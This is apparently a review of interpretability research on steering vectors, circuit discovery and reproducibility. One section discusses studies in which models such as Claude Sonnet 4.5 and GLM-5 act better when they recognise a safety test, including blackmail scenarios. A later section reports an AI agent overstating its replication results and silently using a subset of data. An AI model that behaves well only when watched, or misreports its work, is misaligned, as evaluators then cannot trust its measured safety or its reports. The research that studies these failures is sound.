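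In Llama, only the Spanish vector worked at this length. In Qwen, three other directions did at least as well as the past-tense vector. Two are unsurprising because they came from the difference between correct and scrambled prompts for the same task, but the third was a vector for another task. A researcher who had used only the random control would have concluded that Qwen's past-tense vector was specific, because its effect was three times as large as the control's.

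At the natural length, the task vectors did almost nothing. The model's own activation from the correct prompt also did almost nothing, so no single-layer change of natural size could be expected to do much here. The model may spread the information over several layers and tokens. The successful pushes therefore didn't work by recreating the natural activation at that layer, though the vectors may still point in the right direction. Shih and colleagues picked one task and layer per model because steering worked well there, so the figures of 77 and 26 may not be typical. In the tool-calling experiment, by contrast, a vector at its natural length switched the tool in almost every trial.

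Shih and colleagues also describe a small edit with much better evidence that the model uses it as intended. They fine-tuned a model to track a state through a series of moves and write down each intermediate state. They then changed the internal value of one written state without changing the text. By the rules of the task, the model should apply the next move to the altered value. It did so in 80% of cases in one version of the task and 91% in another, compared with about 2% for equally complex edits in random parts of the activation. When they changed the next move, the answer changed to match.

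A generic push is unlikely to pass this test, because the correct outcome differs from one move to the next. Ordinary steering vectors rarely allow such precise predictions. Checking only a simpler outcome can mislead. In the same model, a task vector produced the desired next state 64% of the time, not far below the 80% for the direct edit. But its push was more than twice as long, and at most 13% of its squared length lay in the part of the activation that stored the state.

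A vector that passes every control at one strength may have a different effect at another. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector to steer a model towards four different tasks at four different coefficients. Because Hewitt designed the vector to do this, the result is weak evidence about how often difference-in-means vectors change their meaning. Still, controls should cover each strength a claim relies on.

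### Hiding the test from the model

The choice of control matters in safety testing. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. According to *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed*, Anthropic's pre-release safety tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 found no misaligned responses, but the model mentioned being evaluated in more than 80% of its reasoning.

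*Tim Hua's Shortform* describes how Anthropic's researchers suppressed Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of being evaluated and reran the tests. They steered the model with SAE features related to evaluation and with vectors from contrasting sentences about real and fictional scenarios, and it then mentioned evaluation less often. If the steered model also misbehaves more, it may have been behaving well before because it recognised the test, or the steering may have made its behaviour worse for unrelated reasons.

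Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the report published with the model, compares several vectors with random controls. In a passage quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, Anthropic says that suppressing one vector, "Testing vs. Conversation", moderately increased misaligned behaviour and reduced mentions of evaluation. The misbehaviour rate rose above that of the unsteered Claude Opus 4.5 but stayed below that of Sonnet 4.5. The other vectors and the random controls had much smaller effects, which makes general damage a less likely explanation. However, this vector had the largest effect of the several tested, so its measured effect may be somewhat inflated.

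A team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, repeated the method on GLM-5, an open-weight model, in a scenario where the model has an opportunity to commit blackmail. According to Smith's *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, an AI-generated news summary of the team's post, the team steered all layers at once and checked that the model could still do mathematics and use tools. Their controls were real contrasts unrelated to evaluation, such as the one between "She placed the book on the bottom shelf" and "She placed the book on the top shelf".

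The book vector affected blackmail about as much as a vector that contrasted evaluation with deployment. Steering towards the bottom shelf typically led to blackmail. Steering towards the top shelf led to no blackmail, and the model often said that it was being evaluated. The book vector thus behaved much like an evaluation vector, despite its name. If it had only damaged the model, we would expect steering in either direction to have similar effects.

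One possible explanation is that the book vector overlaps with the direction for being evaluated. The vector comes from only one pair of sentences, so accidental differences between them don't average out. In the sycophancy audit, an overlap with a cosine of 0.30 was enough to produce nearly three quarters of the effect. Steering at every layer could make a small overlap matter more, because the pushes add up. Researchers can check for overlap by computing the cosine between the two vectors at each layer, without running the model again.

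The GLM-5 result doesn't contradict Anthropic's. If Anthropic's random controls were random directions, they would have been almost perpendicular to the evaluation vector and easier to outperform than a real contrast. The models also differ, as Qwen and Llama did in Shih's experiment. The UK team thinks Anthropic's experiments probably reveal models behaving better because they recognise a test, but wants more evidence. In GLM-5, the effect of steering also sometimes rose and then fell as the strength increased, so a target vector could have a larger effect than a control at one strength and a smaller effect at another.

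The sensible approach is to steer with many unrelated concepts and check whether the evaluation vector's effect stands out from the whole group. Smith suggests that laboratories should rely less on unrelated vectors as a baseline because they are not neutral, but that seems to be a reason to use more of them. Blackmail after evaluation steering was supposed to show what the model does when it thinks nobody is testing it. The book vector, which is unrelated to evaluation, showed that this inference was unsafe for GLM-5, and it could do so only because it had an effect.

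Controls that are close to the target can separate effects that a random direction leaves mixed together. In *Steering towards automated grading degrades alignment*, researchers steered a model towards expecting an automated grader instead of a human one. A reader who repeated part of the experiment split the vector into two narrower versions, one about the evaluator and one about the grading criterion. These are some of the scores from the replication, which the reader describes as rushed:

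| Steering at +0.3 | Agreeableness | Power-seeking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77 | 19 |
| Original vector | 62 | 33 |
| Evaluator only | 68 | 42 |
| Criterion only | 70 | 13 |
| Random direction | 78 | 24 |

The random direction had little effect on agreeableness or power-seeking, so the original vector's effects on both look specific. But the two narrower vectors lowered agreeableness by similar amounts, which suggests that the drop in agreeableness is not specific. The large increase in power-seeking appeared only with the evaluator vector.

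Researchers also have to check that steering suppressed the model's awareness of the test. Fewer mentions of evaluation don't show this, because a model can believe it is being tested without saying so. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) used a method that translates activations into text and found such cases in Opus 4.6. Steering might also make a model incoherent before it changes the model's belief. In *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, the larger models became incoherent before they gave the wrong answer to a factual question, a stand-in for making a model believe that it is not being tested. If misbehaviour doesn't increase after steering, the model may be well behaved, or it may still know that it is in a test.

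Suppressing test awareness doesn't predictably affect safety, even when the suppression succeeds. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) steered several open reasoning models towards and away from test awareness, and found that the effect on safety differed between models. An increase in misbehaviour is therefore not a reliable sign that the steering worked.

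A better check uses a model that is known to behave differently when tested than in ordinary use. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed* describes a model trained to write Python type hints (labels for the kind of data a variable holds) during evaluation but not in deployment. A steering vector made the model act as if it were deployed even during an evaluation. The researchers knew how the deployed model should behave, so they could compare the steered model's behaviour with that. Steering the same model with the unrelated book vector would show whether it can produce the same switch.

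## Do circuit findings depend on analysts' choices in the same way?

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that is thought to carry out a behaviour. Researchers find circuits by corrupting or replacing activations and measuring how the output changes. Their choice of what to put in place of the original activations can change which components look important. In the largest test so far, 7,561 combinations of published settings each produced a circuit for the same behaviour in the same model, and the resulting descriptions disagreed in 73.2% of pairs. Differences in circuit size explain much, but not all, of this disagreement.

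### Replacing an activation is also a push

The standard method is activation patching, which Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe as three runs of the model:

1. Run the model on a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and record its activations.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, such as "The Colosseum is in".
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but give one component the activation it had on the clean prompt.

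If "Paris" becomes more likely in the third run, the component probably carries information about the Eiffel Tower. Researchers can also do the reverse (ablation), starting from the clean prompt and replacing activations to see which replacements make "Paris" less likely.

Replacing an activation a with another activation ã is the same as adding their difference:

a′ = a + (ã − a)

This is the steering equation with a coefficient of 1 and a vector that changes from prompt to prompt. The replacement ã therefore determines both the direction and the size of the change. Setting ã to zero removes the whole activation, while taking ã from a similar prompt may change the activation very little. An analyst who chooses the replacement also chooses the intervention strength, even though there is no coefficient to report.

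### How much noise?

In causal tracing, an early form of patching, the analyst does set a number, the amount of noise used to corrupt the prompt. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used causal tracing to find where GPT-2 XL recalls facts such as the location of the Space Needle. They added random noise to the embeddings of the subject's name (the vectors that enter the first layer), with a standard deviation three times that of the embeddings.

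Across 1,000 facts, the noise reduced the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. The researchers then restored the clean MLP outputs in ten neighbouring layers at a time. Restoring those around layer 17 at the last token of the subject's name raised the probability to 15.0%. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about the subject.

The noise had to be strong for this to work. When its standard deviation equaled that of the embeddings, the answer's probability hardly fell, so restoring an activation could recover little. Meng and colleagues also tried other kinds of noise and called the results robust, but all of them disturbed the embeddings randomly.

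The raw noise level has the same drawback as a raw steering coefficient. Meng and colleagues used noise levels of 0.03 for GPT-NeoX and 0.025 for GPT-J, to match the size of each model's embeddings. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) followed them in adding noise and used a level of 0.094.

Zhang and Nanda repeated the GPT-2 XL experiment on 145 pairs of prompts, swapping one subject for another instead of adding noise. The clear peak around layer 16 largely disappeared. Depending on how many layers they restored at once, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with swapped subjects. On addition and subtraction in GPT-J, however, swapping the numbers gave a peak up to four times as sharp as noise did.

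The peak also depended on restoring several layers together. With noise and a window of five layers, it was 1.75 times the sum of the effects of restoring each layer separately, and restoring single layers produced only a weak peak. The layers may work together, or restoring them jointly may keep corrupted information from re-entering between them.

### Why noise and swapped names disagree

Zhang and Nanda investigated the difference using a task called indirect object identification. The model reads "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" and should continue with "Mary". Kevin Wang and colleagues had found a circuit for this task in GPT-2 small, which included attention heads that copy the right name to the output.

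On normal prompts, these heads directed 58% of their attention to "Mary". When the researchers added noise to the second "John", the heads directed 26% to "Mary" and 21% to "John". When the researchers instead replaced the second "John" with "Mary", the heads kept their usual pattern and copied "John", which was now the right answer. Restoring the heads that control the copying fully recovered the original answer after a swap, but only about half recovered it after noise. This suggests that noise both removes the information and disrupts the mechanism that uses it. Zhang and Nanda call the evidence tentative.

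The choice of score also affects which heads are detected, because a probability can't fall below zero. Some heads in the circuit work against the right answer, so restoring one should make that answer less likely. But after a swap, the original answer's probability was only 3%, so restoring a head could lower it by at most 3 points. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as important if its effect was two standard deviations from the average, which here meant a drop of 2.7 points. They missed one known head of this kind because it produced a drop of only 2.2 points. They did detect it when they used the difference between the two names' logits, which has no lower limit.

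They recommend swaps and logit differences where possible. Analysts must still choose which token to swap. Changing the second "John" did not reveal most of the name-copying heads, while changing the first "John" and "Mary" together revealed them on most metrics.

### Testing a finished circuit

After finding a circuit, researchers measure its faithfulness, meaning how well it reproduces the full model's behaviour on its own. They ablate everything outside the circuit and calculate, for the name task,

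faithfulness = (logit difference with the circuit alone / logit difference in the full model) × 100%

Wang's group reported a faithfulness score of 87% for their circuit. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) re-tested it with different ablation methods. They replaced activations with either an average or those from another prompt, ablated either whole components or individual connections, and applied the circuit either at every token or only at the tokens it specified. Some combinations gave scores above 100% and others below 0%. The version closest to the original hypothesis, which ablated individual connections and applied the circuit only at its specified tokens, had a median score well over 100%.

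Even the choice between averaging before dividing and dividing before averaging changed the score. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Averaging first gives 2 / 2.25, or 89%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Wang's group averaged first, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores when they calculated the percentages first.

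Circuits are therefore difficult to compare between papers. Miller and colleagues listed six choices that define an ablation and found that seven earlier papers had each used a different combination.

Some of this disagreement is between circuits that are both correct. Miller and colleagues also studied a tiny transformer that was compiled from a known program rather than trained. At each position, it outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only information about position, which is the same for every prompt. Replacing that connection's activation with one from another prompt changes nothing, so the connection is left out of the circuit, but setting the activation to zero removes the information, so the connection is included. Both circuits are correct because the two methods test different things. Similarly, in the name task, zero ablation includes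 the mechanism for predicting that a name comes next, whereas average ablation tests only how the model picks the right name.

Changing the noise level can also change what an experiment tests, because a component that matters for a small disturbance may not matter for a large one. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) corrupted GPT-2 small's embeddings at nine noise levels from 0.01 to 5. The components that looked important changed with the level, and the overlap between circuits varied most at around 0.2.

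They also found that circuits changed a good deal when they resampled only the prompts. Two such circuits shared 56% of their combined connections, on average across three models and three tasks. However, some of the circuits in the study were poor, and there is little reason to expect poor circuits to match. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, seven ways of finding a circuit for the name task produced circuits of 3 to 12 connections, and each disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts.

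### 15,840 analyses of one behaviour

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) varied seven choices together, again for the name task in GPT-2 small. Every option came from a published implementation, and Mahale recorded the analysis plan before the main run. The plan had 18,480 combinations, but one of the seven search objectives crashed every time, which left 15,840. No circuit met the required threshold in 8,279 of these, and the other 7,561 produced a claim.

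Fixed code turned each circuit into a statement of the kind a company might file under the European Union's AI Act. The main version recorded whether the circuit was mostly in early, middle or late layers and whether it was sparse, moderate or distributed, which gives nine possible claims. The flip rate is the probability that two analyses picked at random make different claims:

F = 1 − Σ n(n − 1) / (N(N − 1))

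where n is the number of analyses that make a given claim, the sum runs over the claims, and N is the total. Suppose that of ten analyses, five say "early", three say "late" and two say "middle". Then

F = 1 − (5×4 + 3×2 + 2×1) / (10×9) = 1 − 28/90 = 69%

With nine claims and many analyses, the highest possible value is about 89%. Mahale measured 73.2%, and then recalculated the rate using only pairs that agreed on one of the seven choices:

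| Choice | Options planned | Flip rate with this choice fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation metric | 4 | 59.4% |
| Ablation method | 7 | 70.1% |
| Search objective | 7 | 70.2% |
| Threshold for accepting a circuit | 3 | 70.7% |
| Corrupted prompts | 4 | 70.9% |
| Prompt version | 2 | 72.3% |
| Random seed | 5 | 73.1% |

Agreeing on the metric reduced disagreement the most but still left it at 59.4%. The table may understate what broader agreement could achieve, because it shows the effect of fixing only one choice at a time. The combination of ablation method and corrupted prompts accounted for 78.8% of the variation in circuit size, which drives much of the disagreement, so fixing both might remove much more of it than fixing either alone.

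### Large circuits, small circuits and random ones

The most common claim, made in 41.1% of the analyses, was that the circuit is distributed and mostly in early layers. The second most common, made in 28.5%, was that it is sparse and mostly in late layers. Mahale points out that these claims contradict each other. They also describe very different circuits. All 2,692 circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 connections received the same claim, which, given the counts, must have been the first. They therefore make up 87% of the circuits that received it. The largest contain almost a third of the model's 32,491 connections.

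When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, the flip rate fell to 27.5%. Ignoring size in the claim as well left 27.1%, so the analyses still disagreed about the layers in more than a quarter of pairs. Random circuits of equal size flipped in 42.3% of pairs, which means that the discovered circuits contain some information about the model. These averages conceal large differences between sizes:

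| Connections | Analyses | Flip rate, discovered circuits | Flip rate, random circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 45% | 73% |
| 100 | 242 | 58% | 66% |
| 500 | 236 | 43% | 14% |
| 2,000 | 312 | 57% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0% | 0% |

Random circuits with 1,000 or more connections touch all of the model's components, so they always lead to the same claim. Their perfect agreement is therefore not evidence of insight, and the same may be true of the discovered circuits with 10,000 connections. The discovered circuits disagreed in 34 to 58% of pairs at every size up to 2,000 connections, and their average disagreement is only 27.5% mainly because it includes the circuits with 10,000.

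The smallest circuits have the opposite problem, because they got only about half the prompts right (accuracy rose with size from 51% to 95%). If a right answer means ranking the correct name above the other one, guessing would do about as well. Disagreement between such circuits is weak evidence of whether analysts would disagree on a circuit that works. The disagreement at 2,000 connections is probably more informative.

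The threshold rule also skewed the mix of analyses. It discarded 0.3% of the circuits scored for comprehensiveness (how much removing the circuit hurts performance) but 78% of those scored for sufficiency (how well the circuit performs alone). As a result, comprehensiveness accounts for 52% of the remaining analyses instead of the planned 25%. The discarded cases don't count as disagreements, although two analysts would clearly disagree if one reported a circuit and the other found none.

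The 73.2% flip rate therefore applies to this grid. Two real analysts might disagree more or less often, because the grid weights every combination equally, whereas analysts tend to use a few common ones. A different way of turning circuits into claims would also change the rate, although changing the size categories only moved it between 70% and 77%. The rate is an average, so adding methods that agree with one another would lower it, though Mahale regards it as a lower bound because the grid leaves out some defensible methods. The study covers one small model and one task, and Mahale had planned a replication in Pythia-160M but not yet run it.

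### Could different circuits do the same computation?

Two circuits can share few connections and still do the same thing. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* with a copying task, in which the model reads a sequence such as A B C D … A B C and has to produce D. They used rare words in some prompts and common words in others, and extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

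Although the circuits for rare and common words had different connections, which suggested separate mechanisms, connections found only with one group of words improved performance on the other groups almost as much (81 to 97%, depending on the model). In the four larger models, the connections shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. As a check, the researchers trained small models to use two different rules, and the same tests correctly detected the difference.

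The original word group still had a slight advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points. This advantage was statistically significant when Bayat Makou and colleagues replaced activations with those from corrupted prompts, but not when they used averages. They therefore attribute it to the ablation method.

Mahale replies that the circuits in *Explanation Multiplicity* are not interchangeable in this way. If they did the same computation, they should tend to fail on the same prompts. Two of them were both right or both wrong on 60% of prompts, but two circuits that were each right on a random 72% of prompts would also agree on about 60%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.015.

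The low kappa is weak evidence for the smallest circuits, because circuits that guess agree no more often than chance, whatever the full model does. It is stronger evidence for the large circuits, where kappa stayed below 0.05 despite high accuracy. Still, an accurate circuit's few errors may come from the ablation rather than from the computation it shares with the others. The five random seeds also select different prompts, and comparing circuits scored on different prompts would push kappa towards zero. A more direct check would be to test whether one circuit's connections improve another, as Bayat Makou's group did.

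The two studies also address different questions. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) distinguishes several senses in which circuits in different models can be "the same", including what they do and where they are. The distinction is just as useful within one model. Bayat Makou's circuits matched in function, whereas Mahale's claims concern location. Even if all of Mahale's circuits did the same computation, a report that placed it in the early layers would still conflict with one that placed it in the late layers.

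More data or better search methods may not settle such conflicts. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The network was small enough to check every possible circuit. Of these, 85 reproduced its behaviour perfectly, and each had on average 536 consistent interpretations as a set of logic gates. Choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one. Networks that had to learn several functions at once had fewer valid explanations, so the problem may be less severe in models that use their capacity more fully, but nobody can check this by enumerating the circuits of a large language model.

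Méloux and colleagues suggest that uniqueness may not matter if an explanation lets people predict or control the model. Such an explanation would not help an auditor who has to report where in the model a decision is made, because other circuits that do equally well on the same tests may place the decision elsewhere.

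## Have published results been reproduced, and is selective reporting to blame?

Independent researchers have reproduced the basic effects behind several well-known steering results, but these effects often shrink or disappear in other models. Selective reporting could explain some of these failures, but so could real differences between models, missing details in the papers and ordinary tuning. There is little direct evidence that steering researchers hide unfavourable runs, although published results would rarely reveal it if they did.

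### Three kinds of check

The easiest check is to rerun the original code. This may fail only because a file is missing, and even if the code reproduces the published numbers, the paper's interpretation of them may still be wrong. Repeating the study on the same model with new code or new data is harder, but it can expose bugs and lucky results. Researchers can also test the method on other models. If it fails there, the original result may still be correct but apply more narrowly than readers assumed.

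The names for these checks vary. The *Call for Reproducibility Papers* from ECIR, an information retrieval conference, uses "replicability" when a different team uses the same experimental set-up and "reproducibility" when both the team and the set-up are different.

One method can pass the second check and fail the third. Jim Maar and colleagues used difference-in-means vectors to change how often models rhyme. In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) repeated their procedure on Llama 3.2 3B and reproduced their main finding, with steering reducing rhymes from 60% to 30% of lines. In Gemma 2 2B, steering instead raised the share of rhyming lines by 20 percentage points at one strength. The two models still responded in opposite ways when Jacopin matched the size of the intervention.

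### Three methods on many models

In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested three methods that earlier studies had tried on only a few models. They ran DoLa on 10 models, and function vectors and task vectors on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters.

The purpose of DoLa is to make answers more factual. It leaves the activations alone and changes the output scores. Each token's score becomes the logarithm of its probability at the final layer divided by its probability at an earlier layer, so tokens that the model came to favour late gain the most. The original study had tested only the first Llama family. For each model, Da Silva and colleagues tried four ranges of earlier layers, then six values of a cutoff that excludes improbable tokens, and reported the best setting. TruthfulQA and FACTOR are both multiple-choice tests of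 factual accuracy:

| Model | TruthfulQA, score for true answers | FACTOR, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B, as first published | 0.41 → 0.64 | 58% → 62% |
| Llama 1 7B, re-tested | 0.41 → 0.52 | 58% → 63% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.37 → 0.52 | 51% → 48% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.43 → 0.44 | 72% → 73% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.49 → 0.49 | 76% → 76% |
| Qwen 2 72B | 0.63 → 0.46 | 82% → 82% |

About half of the published gain on TruthfulQA came from the scoring. The original study added up DoLa's raw scores as if they were log-probabilities, which can favour answers of a particular length. Outside Llama 1, only Pythia clearly improved on TruthfulQA, and it got worse on FACTOR. Poor tuning probably doesn't explain the weak results, because reporting the best of nine settings favours DoLa and the settings made little difference. However, the researchers chose the TruthfulQA setting by a related score, so Qwen's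 0.46 may not be the best it could reach. They suggest that DoLa's premise is wrong. In the models they examined, right and wrong answers became more probable at the same layer, so comparing them with earlier layers does little to identify the true one.

To make a function vector or a task vector, researchers run a model on examples of a task, such as countries paired with their capitals, and extract a vector that should make the model do the task without examples in the prompt. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads, and researchers add it to the residual stream. A task vector is a whole activation, which replaces the one already there.

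Task vectors have only one setting to tune, the layer, and Da Silva and colleagues tried all of them. For function vectors they also tried eight numbers of heads, from 2 to 1,024, and eight strengths, from 0.5 to 64. In a model with 32 layers, that makes 2,048 settings for each task. They then compared each vector with the accuracy that the same model reached with five worked examples. The table shows how many combinations of model and task passed each mark:

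| Share of that accuracy recovered | Function vectors, default settings | Function vectors, full search | Task vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 50% | 47% | 76% | 69% |
| Over 90% | 20% | 52% | 35% |
| Over 100% | 12% | 28% | 16% |

The search more than doubled the number of function vectors that passed the 90% mark. Some of that increase is luck, because the researchers took the highest score from all the settings on only 50 test pairs per task. The true figure is therefore probably below 52%, which strengthens the negative finding. But the default settings also made the method look less effective than it is. In one Mistral model, the vector for capital cities had no effect until it included 128 heads, while the original study had found about 10 to be enough in GPT-J.

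Failures were common for translation from English into other languages. Task vectors worked reasonably well in all seven tested models with at least 13 billion parameters. Da Silva and colleagues compared architectures and stages of training but could not explain why some models respond and others don't.

### Coffee and coffins

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tried to reproduce Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* with public SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, and the basic results held up. A feature labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" activated on coffee words in English, German and Japanese, and activated more strongly the closer a sentence was to the topic. Without steering, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with a margarita. With a steering coefficient of 2 it chose coffee, and at −2 it avoided coffee in a sentence about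 Swedish breakfasts.

Other labels were wrong. A feature labelled "references to coffee" responded to the letters "coff", including those in "coffin". When the researchers suppressed it in a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote about a casket instead. A "Morocco" feature also responded to "morsel" and "morals", and one for exposure to hazards responded to exposure in photography. A feature labelled as responding to discussions of climate change was active on more than 96% of all tokens.

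The coefficient needed also varied from feature to feature:

| Label (shortened) | Coefficient | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Tennis | 1 | Favourite sport changes from baseball to soccer |
| Tennis | 2 | Favourite sport becomes tennis |
| Effects of coffee on health | 5 | Favourite drink becomes coffee |
| Effects of coffee on health | 6 | Tea first, then coffee |
| Effects of coffee on health | 8 | Tea first, and grammar begins to fail |
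| Regret and sadness | 10 | Cheerful prompts get sad continuations |
| "Would have" and similar phrases | 15 | Many more hypothetical statements |
| Pigeons and airborne topics | 2, 5 and 10 | Example of a bird is an American robin |

Each of these outputs is a single sample. With random sampling, even a very small intervention can change which sport the model names, so the soccer answer may not reveal anything about the tennis feature. The unit of strength is also unclear. In the main text, the coefficient multiplies the feature's own activation, which would have no effect where the feature is inactive. In the appendix, it multiplies the feature's direction. Anthropic instead uses multiples of the maximum activation, so these numbers can't be compared with the ten used for the Golden Gate Bridge.

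Ronge and colleagues present their cases as examples, not as a representative sample. Their SAEs had about 33,000 features per layer, compared with up to 34 million in Anthropic's, and a different model wrote the labels. The replication therefore shows that wrong labels are easy to find in one public set of features, but not how common they are or whether Anthropic's own examples were mislabelled.

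### A rhyme without a recipe

In 2025, Anthropic researchers reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes. They suppressed features for the planned rhyme word and injected a feature for another word. In the poem they examined in detail, this changed the line's ending only when they intervened on the line break before it. They did not publish a steering strength.

Jacopin therefore had to search for one, using seven combinations of open model, feature dictionary and rhyme. The best strength ranged from 1 to 25. The choice of feature mattered even more. In one combination, injecting a different feature for the same rhyme increased the effect from 3.5 to 33,860 times the target word's normal probability. (Even then, the probability was only 0.9%.)

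Steering at the line break did not change the rhyme. In Gemma 2 2B, the injected word became the first word of 703 out of 720 lines, and the model then continued mostly as usual. Endings with the new rhyme increased from 21 to 38 by the score Jacopin had fixed in advance, but that score counted lines that merely repeated the injected word. Among lines without that word, endings with the new rhyme fell from 17 to 0.

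Jacopin also replaced the whole activation at the line break with one from a poem with a different rhyme, a method that requires neither features nor a strength. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement, a difference that chance could explain.

These results don't refute Anthropic's, because Jacopin's models had at most 2.6 billion parameters, far fewer than Haiku, and planning may appear only in larger models. The two studies also found their features in different ways. Anthropic had reported some unfavourable evidence too, finding features for planned words in only about half of its poems. In a random sample of 25 poems, injecting a feature produced the intended ending 70% of the time.

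### Broken code, by humans and by AI

In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent rerun 30 interpretability projects and grade them against a checklist. AI had written 20 of the projects, ten as replications of known results and ten on open questions. The other ten were human researchers' repositories. More than 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check.

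That figure overstates the problem. The agent graded every project three times, and a single failed check in any run counted. Suppose a flawless project faces ten checks in each run and the agent wrongly fails each one 5% of the time. If these errors are independent, the chance of at least one failure across the three runs is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. Some checks were also about tidiness, and the agent agreed with human experts only 30 to 40% of the time on whether code was redundant.

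The AI-written projects had serious faults. In one, the AI tried to replicate the circuit for indirect object identification and concluded that its evidence "strongly supports" the hypothesis, although its circuit retained −4.2% of the model's performance. The fault lies in the AI's replication and is not evidence against the circuit that Kevin Wang's group had found. In another project, on acronyms, the AI calculated the main score from the first 20 examples without saying so. That score was 0.66, and the full data gave 0.72, so the shortcut had made the result look worse.

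The examples from human researchers mostly involved missing or broken files. A repository for a method of erasing concepts lacked the code for two published analyses, and another, for a study of how models track characters' beliefs, contained a notebook that would not open. Outsiders can't rerun those experiments as they stand, but the published results may be correct. Six of the ten human repositories passed the check for reporting statistical uncertainty, and none of the AI-written projects did.

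### What counts as selective reporting?

The most serious kind of selective reporting is hiding unfavourable runs, for example by testing five models and publishing only the two that worked. None of the replications above found a case of this in steering research.

Examples of choices that readers can't check are easier to find. They include Anthropic's unreported strength and Hiramatsu's coefficients, which were chosen by the overall quality of the outputs. Readers can't tell how many other values the researchers considered, or whether they would have kept looking if the results had disappointed them. This doesn't imply bad faith. Hiramatsu and colleagues repeated their analysis with a different random seed and found broadly similar concepts and the same overall trend.

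Striking examples are a different case, because readers can see that they were chosen. The Golden Gate Bridge feature shows that steering can work, but not how often. *Toward Transparent AI* (2022), a survey of interpretability research, called cherry-picking "harmful and pervasive" and criticised showcasing individual successes, often in toy models. That judgement is informed, but it isn't a measurement of how often cherry-picking happens. Ronge and colleagues add that a paper by Marks and colleagues originally promised "non-cherry-picked tasks of practical value" and later dropped the phrase. There could be many reasons for that change.

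Tuning is not selective reporting if researchers disclose it and test the chosen setting on new data. In *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), the researchers chose each strength on a separate half of the questions, although 12 to 15% of their test questions had also been used in the tuning. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) shows only part of its search over strengths, but it explains that some of its main results use a coefficient other than the best one because the best had worse side effects. Rubin and colleagues disclosed that they chose their main introspection setting after seeing the sweep.

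Nobody appears to have counted how many steering papers report their full sweeps. For psychology, *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) cites a survey of more than 2,000 psychologists, of whom 67% admitted to selective reporting and 54% to presenting a hypothesis as if they had formed it before seeing the results. The paper suggests running the same survey in machine learning. Psychology's rates may not apply to steering, because researchers can easily try hundreds of settings, but outsiders can also easily repeat their experiments when the model is open.

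### Why selection leaves few traces

*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) examines whether an auditor can detect selection in another kind of AI explanation. A counterfactual explanation describes what would have changed a decision, such as a higher income for a rejected loan applicant. One decision usually has many valid explanations, so the provider can choose which to give.

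The researchers used real data to simulate a provider called Bob, who claimed to report the explanation that changed the fewest features but secretly avoided any that changed sex, relationship or marital status. An auditor with Bob's code checked the first ten cases and found nothing wrong, because many explanations tied for the fewest changes. Eight of the first 100 cases revealed the deception. If 8% of all cases do, a random check of ten will miss it 43% of the time (0.92¹⁰). When Bob instead claimed to minimise the total distance between the original case and the altered one, there were fewer ties and ten cases were enough to expose him.

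Random variation can also hide cherry-picking. Hinns and colleagues compared restricted and unrestricted explanations in 100 pairs of runs with different random seeds. In 25 pairs, the restricted explanations changed fewer features on average, so the cherry-picked set looked better by Bob's stated standard. Bob could also look at the explanations first and then announce whichever reasonable criterion favours the one he likes.

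Sharing the code doesn't solve this problem, because it reproduces what Bob reported and not what he discarded. The same is true of steering. Code that applies a strength of 4 at layer 15 will return the published score whether the researchers tried one setting or 110. With an open model, outsiders can run their own sweep and see whether the published setting is an isolated peak, but they still won't know which results the original team saw. (Hinns and colleagues studied tables of personal data, so their detection rates don't apply to steering, only the reasoning.)

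### Innocent explanations

Real differences between models explain much of the DoLa result. The method still helped Llama 1 on both tests after the scoring correction, so the original finding was probably real for that model. But the same pattern would appear if someone had tried several models and published the one that worked.

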